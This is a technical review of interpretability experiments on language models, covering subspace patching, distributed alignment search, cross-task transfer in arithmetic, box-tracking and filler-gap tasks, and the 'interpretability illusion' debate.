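In a heading, Tang and colleagues state that the circuits use "the same subspaces". They call the subspaces similar in a figure caption and "functionally equivalent" in the discussion of the results. Functional equivalence is a weaker claim than sameness, because patching either of two subspaces can have the same effect even if they share only some of their directions. The cross-test directly supports functional equivalence. The claim that the subspaces are the same depends on the overlap measurement, which is harder to assess because the text doesn't include a formula for it, the number of directions in each mask, or a random baseline for comparison.

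The sizes of the masks also matter for the cross-test. A mask that included all the candidate directions would transfer every difference they contain, including both positions. The sparsity penalty should prevent this, but how well it did so depends on how many directions it left. Transferring both positions would be strong evidence of a narrow shared channel if each mask kept ten of the roughly 500 candidates, but weak evidence if each kept 300. A good control would patch using random masks with the same number of directions and the same spread of variance. If these failed to produce "jade" and "map", the trained masks would have to succeed because of the particular directions they selected.

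Two signals could be separate even if their masks are small and overlap completely, because a mask can only include or exclude whole components. Suppose the description position moves the vector along $\mathbf{c}_1+\mathbf{c}_2$ and the PUT position moves it along $\mathbf{c}_1-\mathbf{c}_2$, where $\mathbf{c}_1$ and $\mathbf{c}_2$ are two candidate components. These directions are orthogonal, so a head could read one signal without the other. But replacing either signal completely requires both components, so both masks would select the same pair and their overlap would be 1. Each mask would then transfer both positions. Distributed alignment search could test for this case.

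A stricter training target would also help, because the existing loss rewards the mask for producing "jade" but does not require the model to keep "photo". Davies and colleagues included such a requirement when they searched for components that carry a variable's value but not the arithmetic operation. If a search with both requirements found a subspace that changed "apple" to "jade" and preserved "photo", the model would have separable directions for the two positions. If a search that can learn any direction repeatedly failed to find one, the case for a single channel would be much stronger.

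### Changing only one position

In the example, the counterfactual changes the positions of both correct objects, but the effect on the added object is weaker evidence that the patch transfers a position. The description has seven phrases, so "jade" is one of six wrong choices, and a patch is unlikely to produce it consistently without information about which phrase to choose. There are only two PUT sentences, so "map" is the only wrong choice, and a patch might produce it just by disrupting the link to "photo", without transferring a position.

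"Map" is also a strong competitor before any patch. Tang and colleagues found that a PUT sentence raises the logit of its object even when it names a box other than the queried one, though by less than when it names the queried box. They report higher intervention accuracy for the added object than for the described one and attribute this to stronger positional signals near the end of the context. The smaller number of alternatives could explain part of the difference.

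A counterfactual that shuffled only the description would distinguish between these explanations. It would still need new objects throughout, but the PUT sentences would keep their order. The added object would be in the second PUT sentence in both runs, so a patch that transferred only positions should leave "photo" in place.

| Mask used for the patch | If the circuits use separate subspaces | If they share one subspace | If the patch disrupts the added object |
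|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for "jade" | jade, photo | jade, photo | jade, map |
| Trained for "map" | apple, photo | jade, photo | map in place of photo |

The middle two columns differ only for the mask trained for "map". If that mask still produced "jade" when the order of the PUT sentences had not changed, it must carry the described object's position. The last column would show that the "map" answers in the original experiment could have come from something other than a transferred position. Shuffling only the PUT sentences would test the reverse, and using three or more PUT sentences would make a correct prediction less likely to occur by chance.

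The single change would also show whether the model can represent the two positions independently. At the final "the", the vector has to represent both "first description phrase" and "second PUT sentence". If a patch in the shared subspace can change one and preserve the other, that subspace holds two values that later heads can read separately. The existing experiment replaces both values at once, so it cannot show how the subspace combines them.

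Oh and Demberg used separate counterfactuals of this kind for their prompts with swapped boxes. A typical prompt describes the contents of three boxes, swaps two of the boxes, and asks about one of those two. In three experiments, they changed only the queried box in one, only the box it swaps with in another, and only the correct object in the third. Information about the boxes had its effect mainly after the swap sentence and reached the answer through several intermediate tokens, whereas information about the object came directly from the token where the prompt first mentions it. If all three had changed together, a patch at any of these tokens might have changed the answer, and the routes would have been hard to distinguish.

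Oh and Demberg also separated an object's location from its name by patching only where the heads attend. When the counterfactual changed the objects but kept the correct box in the same place, patching Group B's attention raised the logit of the counterfactual's object by only 0.26. When the counterfactual instead placed the correct answer at a different position, the patch raised the logit of the object at that position in the original prompt by 6.79. This is good evidence that Group B's heads select a location. Oh and Demberg did not compare the directions used by swap prompts and ordinary descriptions, so the result does not show whether they are the same.

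### Retrieval without position

The box experiment detects only positional retrieval, and a model can also find objects in other ways. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguished three of them with prompts about people and what they love. In one original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. The counterfactual asks about Ann, who now comes second and loves pie. After a patch at the last token, the three kinds of retrieval predict different answers:

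| Kind of retrieval | What the patch carries over | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The name in the question, "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" itself | pie |

Across nine models, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a mixture of all three. In longer prompts of 20 three-item groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it explained only about 20 per cent of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B's answers, and many of the other answers were objects near the predicted position.

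Lexical retrieval requires the answer's token to contain information about the word in the question. In the box prompts, the object comes before its label, and a token cannot attend to later ones, so "apple" cannot contain information about "Box 1". Reflexive retrieval is still possible, but the counterfactual's correct objects, "orange" and "pear", do not appear in the original prompt, so a pointer to either would match no token there. The box experiment would therefore not reveal a difference in how the two circuits use such pointers.

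Including them would require the counterfactual's correct objects to appear elsewhere in the original prompt, as "pie" does in the example above. Omitting them probably matters less in the box task than it would with 20 groups, because there are fewer positions to confuse in seven phrases and two PUT sentences.

### Object names and a second model

Tang and colleagues repeated the mask training on the same prompts with "orange" and "pear" as the targets, again patching at the final "the". This isolates the directions that carry the objects' names instead of their positions. As before, each mask worked about equally well for both objects, and the overlap was high, this time around layers 30 to 40.

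This is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than the result for position. CodeLlama-13B has only 40 layers, and near the end of the model the vector at "the" must represent the next word in a form that the output matrix can read. Every task uses the same output matrix, so two circuits that end by naming an object would share many directions even if they had found the object in different ways. The dataset also has 100 possible objects, so the masks may need many more directions to transfer an object's name than to transfer one of a few positions, and larger masks share more directions by chance.

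The second model, Gemma-2-2B, gave similar results for the subspaces that carry position. Its two circuits also had high overlap in Groups A and B and little in C and D. The swap results differed somewhat, as all the groups except C were largely interchangeable. Which object Group C favoured seemed to depend on the circuit it came from.

The head overlap in this smaller model should be interpreted cautiously because some of the groups are tiny. The search found 16 Group B heads for DESCRIPTION but only two for PUT, so the overlap coefficient for Group B can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The PUT circuit also performed too poorly at first, so Tang and colleagues added heads until it reached 90 per cent of the full model's accuracy on the added object. This brought its Group B to four heads. The DESCRIPTION circuit named the described object more reliably than the full model, which suggests that some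 heads outside the circuit suppress that object.

### Prompts with two right answers

CodeLlama-13B rarely names both objects on these prompts, and Gemma-2-2B gives a complete answer on only about 1 per cent of prompts with one PUT sentence. The circuits therefore show how the models retrieve each object, but not how they successfully combine the two.

Keeping only the prompts where the model gets the first word right removes relatively few prompts for CodeLlama-13B. It removes a larger share for Gemma-2-2B, for which Tang and colleagues report first-word accuracies of 62 and 71 per cent. This filtering is reasonable when the aim is to explain a successful computation, but the result may not apply to prompts the model gets wrong.

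The filter also accepts either object as the first word, so the model may be about to output "apple" on some prompts and "photo" on others. Averaging over both cases could hide a difference between them. Reporting the patching results separately for each case would show whether the mask trained for "jade" also moves the added object when the model was about to output the described one.

The meaning of the accuracies also depends on the scoring rule. For the head swaps, an object counted as correct if it was among the top two words. It is unclear from the text whether the same rule applied to the subspace patches. If an object had to rank first, the accuracies for "jade" and "map" could not total more than 100 per cent, even for a mask that transferred both positions perfectly.

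A model that reliably names both objects would provide a better test. On prompts with several kinds of operation, one of them on the queried box, Llama-3.1-70B gave the complete answer 91 per cent of the time after two worked examples, compared with 16 per cent for CodeLlama-13B. Tang and colleagues did not trace the circuits in the larger model because patching it takes too much computation. The worked examples could also change how the model does the task. In their separate analysis of prompts that remove objects, two examples weakened a positional effect in CodeLlama-13B.

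## Using one task's subspace on another task

Overlap measures show how close two subspaces are, but not whether patching one would have the same effect as patching the other. To measure cross-task transfer, an experimenter finds a subspace on task A and tests it on task B. The test can use only the directions from task A, or also the values along those directions.

### Reusing directions and inserting activations

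When an experimenter reuses directions, the original and counterfactual runs are both on task B. Only the projection $P_A$ comes from task A:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_o^B + P_A(\mathbf{h}_c^B - \mathbf{h}_o^B).$$

If this patch works, the information that controls the answer in task B lies, at least in part, along the directions found for task A. When an experimenter inserts activations, the counterfactual run is on task A and the original run is on task B:

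$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_o^B + P(\mathbf{h}_c^A - \mathbf{h}_o^B).$$

Here $P$ may project onto either task's subspace or a combination of both. This patch works only if the later layers, while processing task B, respond to values from task A as they would to values from task B.

Suppose task A stores the positions "first", "second" and "third" as 1, 2 and 3 along a direction $\mathbf{v}$. The table shows the results the two tests would give for three ways task B might store these positions.

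| How task B stores positions | Reusing $\mathbf{v}$ within task B | Inserting "first" from task A along $\mathbf{v}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Along $\mathbf{v}$, as 1, 2 and 3 | Works | Task B gets "first" |
| Along $\mathbf{v}$, as 3, 2 and 1 | Works | Task B gets "third" |
| Along a direction orthogonal to $\mathbf{v}$ | No effect | No effect |

Reusing one task's subspace on another tests whether the two tasks share directions, while inserting one task's activations into the other tests whether they use the same values along those directions. In the box study, Tang and colleagues reused directions but applied both masks to the same pairs of prompts, so their result does not show whether the model uses the same values for a place in the description as for a place among the PUT sentences.

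Insertion also transfers any other differences between the tasks along the patched directions. A sum and a question about months differ in more ways than two prompts on the same task, so the patch might, for example, carry a signal that the next word should be a number. This makes a failed insertion hard to interpret, but a successful insertion is stronger evidence of a common code than successful reuse is.

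### Normalised recovery

The raw effect of a transferred subspace depends partly on how easy task B is to manipulate. Juan and colleagues correct for this with normalised recovery. Let $E_{A\to B}$ be the effect on task B of the subspace found on task A, $E_{B\to B}$ the effect of task B's own subspace, called the native effect, and $E_{\text{rand}\to B}$ the effect of a random subspace of the same size. Then

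$$\tau_{A\to B} = \frac{E_{A\to B} - E_{\text{rand}\to B}}{E_{B\to B} - E_{\text{rand}\to B}}.$$

Suppose a transferred subspace reaches an intervention accuracy of 50 per cent on a task where the native subspace reaches 80 and a random one 5. The recovery is $45/75 = 0.6$. On a harder task, where the native subspace reaches only 40 per cent and a random one still reaches 5, a transferred accuracy of 26 per cent also gives $21/35 = 0.6$. A recovery of 0 means that the transferred subspace does no better than a random one, and 1 means that it does as well as the native one. Recovery can exceed 1 because the search on task B may not have found the best subspace.

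As with overlap, the baseline should favour directions along which the activations vary, so Juan and colleagues draw the random subspace from the leading principal components of task B's activations. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also reports a learned subspace's effect only as a margin above baselines, one of which is a random subspace. The ratio becomes unreliable when the native effect is small, because the numerator and denominator are then both small differences between noisy numbers.

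### Months, weekdays, hours and sums

Feucht and colleagues inserted activations to find out how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" At the token for the month, the model represents the twelve months in a circle, so it might find the answer by moving six steps around that circle. Or it might add 6 and 8, as it would for "6+8=", and convert 14 into February.

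The model's errors suggest that it adds the two numbers rather than moving around a circle of months. It answered every question correctly when the numbers added up to 12 or less, but only 55 per cent of questions when they added up to more. If it were moving around a circle, going past December should be no harder than any other step, because a circle has no starting point.

Feucht and colleagues ran DAS separately for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. In each case, they searched the last token for the starting item, the number to add and the result. The table shows the intervention accuracy, in per cent, of the best subspaces at layer 18. The subspaces for the two inputs are from just before the layer's MLP, and those for the result are from just after it.

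| Task | Starting item | Number to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

After the MLP at layer 18, accuracy for the starting month falls by about 80 points, and the result can now be patched. This MLP therefore seems to combine the inputs in all four tasks, although in plain addition the two inputs are harder to separate even before this point. Combining the inputs at the same layer suggests that the tasks share a mechanism, but the MLP could still write their results along different directions.

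Feucht and colleagues tested this possibility by inserting activations. When they patched from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", whatever the original question was. At layer 18, these patches gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the rate was about the same as the unpatched model's accuracy over the same range of numbers. The patched model did not answer "14", so the patch changed the sum without turning the question into an addition problem.

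Feucht and colleagues also patched in the other direction. Inserting activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should make the model answer 14. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114, and it never output a month. They suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds digit in questions about months because those questions never require one. Counting 114 as a success is reasonable when the test is whether the patch transfers the last two digits, but the extra 100 shows that the two codes partly differ.

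These patches also show that the subspace holds the sum rather than the month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers when patched into an addition prompt. When the model gave the wrong month for "twenty months after October", the patch could still reveal the correct sum of 30. The patch revealed the correct sum for 63 per cent of the questions that the model answered incorrectly. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the correct month.

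All these patches use the union of two subspaces. Feucht and colleagues put the directions for both tasks in one matrix, make them orthonormal and patch everything they span. For months and addition, this gives up to $8 + 16 = 24$ dimensions. Using the union makes sense because a patch along the addition directions alone might leave part of the original month's value in place, where it could interfere with the inserted one. A successful patch shows that somewhere within those dimensions, an addition prompt supplies values that the later layers can convert into the right month, but it does not show that either task's own subspace would have been enough. Patching each task's subspace separately would show how much of the effect depends on the directions they share.

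The weekdays show how two tasks can use the same kind of code with different values. Feucht and colleagues expected Monday to count as 1, but patches from weekdays into addition gave numbers that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday counted as 5. The same shift predicted the answers reasonably well when they patched from addition into weekdays. But when they steered the model with directions from probes trained on addition, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They have no good explanation for either numbering. A constant shift would not affect a test that only reuses directions, because it cancels when both runs are about weekdays.

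A few neurons in the layer 18 MLP account for much of the effect. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons whose output direction had a cosine above 0.4 with its projection onto a task's result subspace. They found 28 for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of the neurons for the other tasks were among the 28 for addition. Setting these 28 to zero lowered accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent on sums, and from 81 to 37 per cent on questions about adding as many as twelve months. When they set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero, accuracy was 86 per cent on the sums and 78 per cent on the month questions. This is more direct evidence of a common step than the patches alone, because the same neurons write the result in each task. The findings cover only addition, in one model, and do not explain how later layers convert 14 into February.

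### Arithmetic in text and images

Juan and colleagues reused directions to compare arithmetic in text and images. They gave Gemma4-12B-it additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99, either as text or as a picture of the same expression in black type on white. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they learned a 22-dimensional subspace at layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer.

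The table shows the average normalised recovery, in per cent, from using one condition's subspace on another. The last column shows the result of translating between the subspaces with a fitted map.

| What differs between the conditions | Reused directions | Fitted map |
|---|---|---|
| Operation only | 77.3 | 82.8 |
| Format only | 53.2 | 91.4 |
| Operation and format | 37.8 | 80.7 |

Addition and subtraction thus share much of their code when the format is the same. Their subspaces in text overlap by only 0.45, so the shared directions must matter more than the rest. Transfer between formats is weaker and asymmetric. The subspace for addition in images recovered 60 per cent of the effect on addition in text, but the text subspace recovered only 30 per cent of the effect on addition in images.

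To find the map, Juan and colleagues took matching pairs of problems in both formats. For each pair, they recorded how the coordinates in each format's subspace change from one problem to the other, for example when the result changes from 52 to 71. Let $\Delta\mathbf{z}_A$ be this change in text and $\Delta\mathbf{z}_B$ the change in images. They looked for a rotation $Q$ and a single scale factor $\alpha$ that minimise

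$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta\mathbf{z}_B^{(i)} - \alpha Q\,\Delta\mathbf{z}_A^{(i)}\rVert^2, \qquad Q^\top Q = I.$$

On new problems, they measured the change in text, translated it, and added it to the image run along the directions of the image subspace:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_o^B + V_B\,\alpha Q\,\Delta\mathbf{z}_A.$$

The 53.2 per cent result comes from reusing text directions with values from images, or the reverse. The 91.4 per cent result comes from translating values from one format and inserting them along the other format's own directions. The higher result means that a change measured in text, once translated, has nearly the same effect on an image problem as a change measured in images.

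The next table separates the parts of the map for patches between formats with the same operation.

| Method | Addition, text to image | Subtraction, text to image | Addition, image to text | Subtraction, image to text | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused directions | 30.3 | 53.4 | 59.9 | 69.2 | 53.2 |
| Rotation | 53.1 | 81.1 | 70.4 | 82.8 | 71.8 |
| Rotation and scale | 79.1 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 93.2 | 91.4 |
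| Any linear map | 88.9 | 99.3 | 100.1 | 97.0 | 96.3 |

The scale factor is about 0.65 from text to images and 1.28 in the other direction, so the same change in the result moves the activation less for images than for text. A random rotation recovers almost nothing, which shows that the fitted rotation matters. Allowing any linear map adds only about five points, so a rotation and one scale factor capture most of the relation.

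Another control, which applied the scale factor without the rotation, recovered only 0.6 per cent. This result is less informative than it looks, because the axes that DAS finds within a subspace are arbitrary. The first coordinate in text has no particular relation to the first coordinate in images, so leaving out the rotation amounts to choosing a random one. A test of insertion without translation would add the text change to the image run along the change's original directions in the residual stream.

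Combining maps also works almost as well as fitting one directly. To get from addition in text to subtraction in images, one can change the format and then the operation, or the reverse. Across the four changes of this kind, either order recovered 79.9 per cent, compared with 80.7 per cent for a map fitted directly. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) also found that aligning the subspaces of two domains made transfer between them more effective, especially for a component that had transferred inconsistently without alignment.

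These results show that low overlap between two tasks' subspaces can mean that the tasks arrange their information in unrelated ways, or that they use the same arrangement along different directions. Measuring overlap or reusing one task's directions on the other cannot distinguish these cases, but fitting a rotation between the subspaces can. The experimenter supplies the rotation, so it does not show that the model itself translates between the formats. Later layers may read each set of directions separately.

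### The digit about to be written

In all four conditions, the model is about to write a digit when the patch takes place. The subspaces might therefore resemble each other only because they prepare the same kind of output, as with the object names in the box task. Juan and colleagues tested this by splitting each subspace into a part that directly affects the choice of the next digit and a part that does not.

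The output matrix has one vector for each of the ten digits. Subtracting their average from each leaves vectors that span nine dimensions, and only a change within these dimensions can directly favour one digit over another. Let the columns of $U$ be an orthonormal basis for these nine dimensions. Juan and colleagues rotated the axes of each 22-dimensional subspace so that nine axes contain all of the subspace's overlap with $U$. The other 13 axes form a matrix $L$ with $U^\top L = 0$. A change along these 13 axes can favour one digit over another only if later layers convert it into a change within the nine dimensions spanned by $U$.

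The patch loses almost all its effect without the overlap with $U$. Patching along the 13 other directions alone produced the complete counterfactual answer in only 3 to 6 per cent of cases. When Juan and colleagues removed nine random dimensions instead, intervention accuracy was still 34 to 79 per cent, so the loss was not simply due to the smaller subspace.

Those 13 directions nevertheless hold information about the result. Juan and colleagues fitted maps between conditions using 80 of the 100 possible results and tested them on the other 20. After they applied the maps, the nearest match among the 20 was the correct number 75.5 per cent of the time. Random 13-dimensional subspaces that did not overlap with $U$ reached 38.3 per cent, and shuffling the numbers before fitting reduced the score to chance, about 5 per cent. The similarity between conditions therefore extends beyond the directions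 that select the next digit.

Juan and colleagues used a mixed patch to show what the model uses this information for. They took the nine directions from a run with one result, such as 52, and the 13 directions from a run with another, such as 57. Both numbers start with 5, so the two parts of the patch correspond to the same next digit and differ only in the digit after it.

| Source of the nine directions | Source of the 13 directions | Result of the patch |
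|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 52 in 80% of cases |
| 52 | 57 | 57 in 69% of cases, 52 in 4% |
| 52 | An unrelated number | 57 in 9% of cases |

The probability of the first digit was about 96 per cent in each of the first two cases. The 13 directions thus had almost no effect on the first digit but largely determined the second. The model had apparently computed the whole result and kept part of it for the next step.

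This rules out the explanation that the similarity reflects only the next digit, but it could still reflect the whole coming answer, since the model outputs the second digit too. Juan and colleagues found much the same arrangement when the model only had to repeat a number such as 43. After translation from this copying task, the nearest match was correct 65 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for translation between arithmetic conditions in a matched test. They therefore interpret the 13 directions as holding a number that the model is about to write, not something specific to arithmetic.

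The causal evidence is also more limited than the geometric evidence. The mixed patches combined values from the same condition, and the comparison between conditions measured only how well the arrangements match. A stronger test would translate the 13 coordinates from a text run, insert them into an image run, and check the second digit.

A second model, Ministral-3-14B, gave similar results for the split and mixed patches, although its 32-dimensional subspaces had weaker control, with native accuracies of 30 to 40 per cent. Mixed patches produced the second number in 31 per cent of cases, about as often as ordinary patches produced the intended number (29 per cent). Random subspaces also did well in the matching test, scoring 72 per cent against 93 per cent for the learned ones, so information about the result is evidently spread widely through the model's residual stream.

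### Filler-gap constructions

In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. If "that" replaces "who", the verb needs an object after it, such as "him". In many theories of grammar, questions, relative clauses and several other constructions involve the same kind of dependency between a filler and a gap.

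Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models also treat filler-gap constructions alike. They used seven constructions, each with a version that has a filler and a version without one. The table shows the expected next word in brackets and how often each construction occurs in a corpus of 16,622 sentences. The count for embedded questions covers both types.

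| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) | 308 |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked (.) | I wonder if the man liked (him) | 308 |
| Main question | Who did the man like (?) | Did the man like (him) | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) | 504 |
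| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked (was) | That the man liked (it) | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked (.) | Actually, the man liked (the boy) | 6 |

They used DAS to learn one direction at each layer and word position in three Pythia models. Patching along this direction should make a sentence without a filler continue as if it had one. In one experiment, they trained each direction on all but one construction and tested it on the remaining one. In another, they trained it on one construction and tested it on all the others. Both the source and the target of each test patch came from the test construction, so these experiments reuse directions but do not insert activations from another construction.

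The score is the change in log odds. If a full stop is the expected word with a filler and "him" without one,

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p_{\text{patch}}(\text{.})}{p_{\text{patch}}(\text{him})} - \log\frac{p_{\text{orig}}(\text{.})}{p_{\text{orig}}(\text{him})}.$$

A score of 3 means the patch multiplies the odds of a full stop rather than "him" by about 20. At each word position, Boguraev and colleagues used the highest average score of any layer.

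They also varied whether the filler was a person or a thing, as in "who the man liked" and "what the man built". The next table gives average scores for Pythia-1.4B, calculated from their regression, in the experiment that left out one construction.

| Test sentences | At the filler | At "the" | At the noun | At the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructions in training, same kind of filler | 4.04 | 3.97 | 2.99 | 11.55 |
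| Construction left out, same kind of filler | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 10.83 |
| Constructions in training, other kind of filler | 1.16 | 2.55 | 1.59 | 7.09 |
| Construction left out, other kind of filler | 0.54 | 1.83 | 0.95 | 6.77 |

When applied to a new construction, a direction therefore keeps about half its effect at the filler and nearly all of it at the verb. At the filler, changing the filler from a person to a thing reduces the effect more than changing the construction does. The direction evidently carries some information about the particular filler as well as about the presence of a gap.

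The model is about to choose the next word at the verb, so the high scores there raise the same question as the digits did. A direction that only favoured a full stop over a pronoun would transfer between several of the constructions. Boguraev and colleagues controlled for this with sentences whose verbs either take an object or do not, as in "liked" and "ran". These sentences have the same continuations but no filler. In a second control, the model had to choose between "is" and "are". The effect on both controls was significantly smaller at every position, so the transfer is not just a preference for certain words.

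Embedded questions and relative clauses gained the least from directions trained on the other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions develop their own mechanisms, while rare ones depend on the mechanisms of similar, common constructions. Pseudo-clefts fit this account, since they are rare and respond strongly to directions trained on other constructions. But topicalization is just as rare and responds weakly, and directions trained on relative clauses transfer poorly even though relative clauses are the most common of the seven constructions. The proposed explanation is that topicalization and relative clauses have little in common grammatically with the others. This is plausible, but seven constructions are too few to separate the effects of frequency and similarity.

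The way they normalised the scores adds to the uncertainty. They divided the effect on the test construction by the effect on the training construction, whereas normalised recovery divides by the test construction's native effect. Transfer will therefore seem high for a construction that any suitable patch can change easily, which could explain part of the result for pseudo-clefts.

In a small model trained on 100 million words of text meant to resemble what a child might encounter, Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, found the opposite of what the frequency account predicts. Directions trained on main questions scored 10.56 on main questions and 6.21 on topicalization. Directions trained on topicalization scored 9.79 on topicalization and 7.82 on main questions. Dividing each transferred score by the native score on the same test sentences gives 63 per cent from main questions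 to topicalization and 74 per cent in the other direction. Directions trained on topicalization, the rare construction, therefore transferred better, although the difference disappeared with more training.

Transfer also depends on sentence structure. Boguraev and colleagues tested directions from one-clause sentences on longer ones such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked up to "nurse", where the input does not yet indicate that a second clause will follow. Their effect dropped at "said" and recovered gradually, becoming clear again at "liked", where the gap is. Between those two words, the model may use another direction to represent the filler.

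In some sentences, a gap is only partly acceptable. "I know what she looked down and saw" sounds natural, but "I know what she drank whiskey and played" does not. Boguraev and Mahowald (*Causal Drawbridges*, 2026) trained directions on simple embedded questions and tested them on 33 phrases of this kind in three small models. They subtracted the effect of control directions trained with the expected answers swapped. The patch had a larger effect on phrases where the model more strongly predicted a gap. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the models use their ordinary mechanism for these sentences but block it to varying degrees.

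The same correlation could arise without a common mechanism being blocked. If a model's runs on the "what" and "that" versions of an unacceptable sentence differ little in any way that affects the next word, patching even a direction trained on that sentence would have a small effect. Normalised recovery could separate these explanations. If it remained high for the unacceptable phrases, the direction would still carry whatever signal was left, but if it fell, the model would be using other directions.

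## When a successful patch misleads

A patch can change a model's answer exactly as predicted even though the model does not normally use the patched direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and call it an interpretability illusion. Any search that chooses directions by their effect on the output risks finding such a direction, although masks over principal components are less likely to do so than DAS.

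### Two directions that work only together

A patch along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ can work only if the two runs differ along $\mathbf{v}$ and later components respond to changes along it. A direction that the model uses for the task meets both conditions. But a search can also find a direction that meets both by combining two unrelated directions that meet one condition each.

Let $\mathbf{v}_{\text{disc}}$ be a disconnected direction: the two runs differ along it, but nothing downstream reads it. Let $\mathbf{v}_{\text{dorm}}$ be a dormant direction: later components would respond to a change along it, but its value is almost the same in both runs. Patching the disconnected direction does nothing because the model ignores the change, and patching the dormant direction does nothing because there is no difference to insert. Now suppose the two are orthogonal unit vectors and the experimenter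 patches along $\mathbf{v} = (\mathbf{v}_{\text{disc}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{dorm}})/\sqrt2$. The patched state is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_o + \tfrac12\,\delta\,(\mathbf{v}_{\text{disc}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{dorm}}), \qquad \delta = \mathbf{v}_{\text{disc}}\cdot(\mathbf{h}_c - \mathbf{h}_o).$$

The difference $\delta$ comes entirely from the disconnected direction, but the patch adds $\delta/2$ along the dormant direction, where it affects later components.

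Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first hidden unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the number. The table shows patches from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$.

| Direction patched | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
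| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The last two patches give the same output. But in the third row, the unit that carries the number still holds 1, and the output changes only because $h_2$ has a value it never takes in an ordinary run.

### The illusion in GPT-2

An MLP layer has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer maps 3,072 hidden activations to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations cannot affect the layer's output.

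Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the task with Mary and John. In this task, the inhibition heads write the position of the repeated name at the last token, and the mover heads use it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for the repeated name's position in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

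They then split each direction into parts that later computation can and cannot read. For the MLP, its output matrix determines the split. In the residual stream, at least one later head can read each direction, so there they counted as readable only the 192 dimensions that the three main mover heads use in their queries. A fall of 100 per cent in the table means that the average logit difference between the two names has dropped to zero.

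| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that the output matrix ignores eliminates over two thirds of the direction's effect. Replacing all the hidden activations makes the model slightly more confident in its original answer, which would be surprising if the MLP carried the position. By contrast, the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect. The inhibition heads write along this direction, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the mover heads' attention is most sensitive.

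When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, a direction in the layer could produce an even stronger effect. The effect therefore does not depend on what the MLP has learned. They expect similar directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the signal that these components pass, so its hidden activations vary with that signal, and its output matrix can write along the signal's direction.

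The residual stream is safer to patch because every update at that token passes through it, so a signal from an earlier component cannot bypass the patch. The study's 2024 published version therefore recommends patching there and checking the result by other means. The box study patched the residual stream, so the MLP result does not apply to it directly.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that the test based on readable parts would also reject good explanations.

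Wu and colleagues use the $h_3$ direction in the small network as their example. Only changes along the output weights, $(0,2,1)$, affect the output, so the readable part of $(0,0,1)$ is $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. Patching $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5, but they calculate that patching the readable part gives an output of only 1.8. By this test, the direction that carries the number would count as an illusion.

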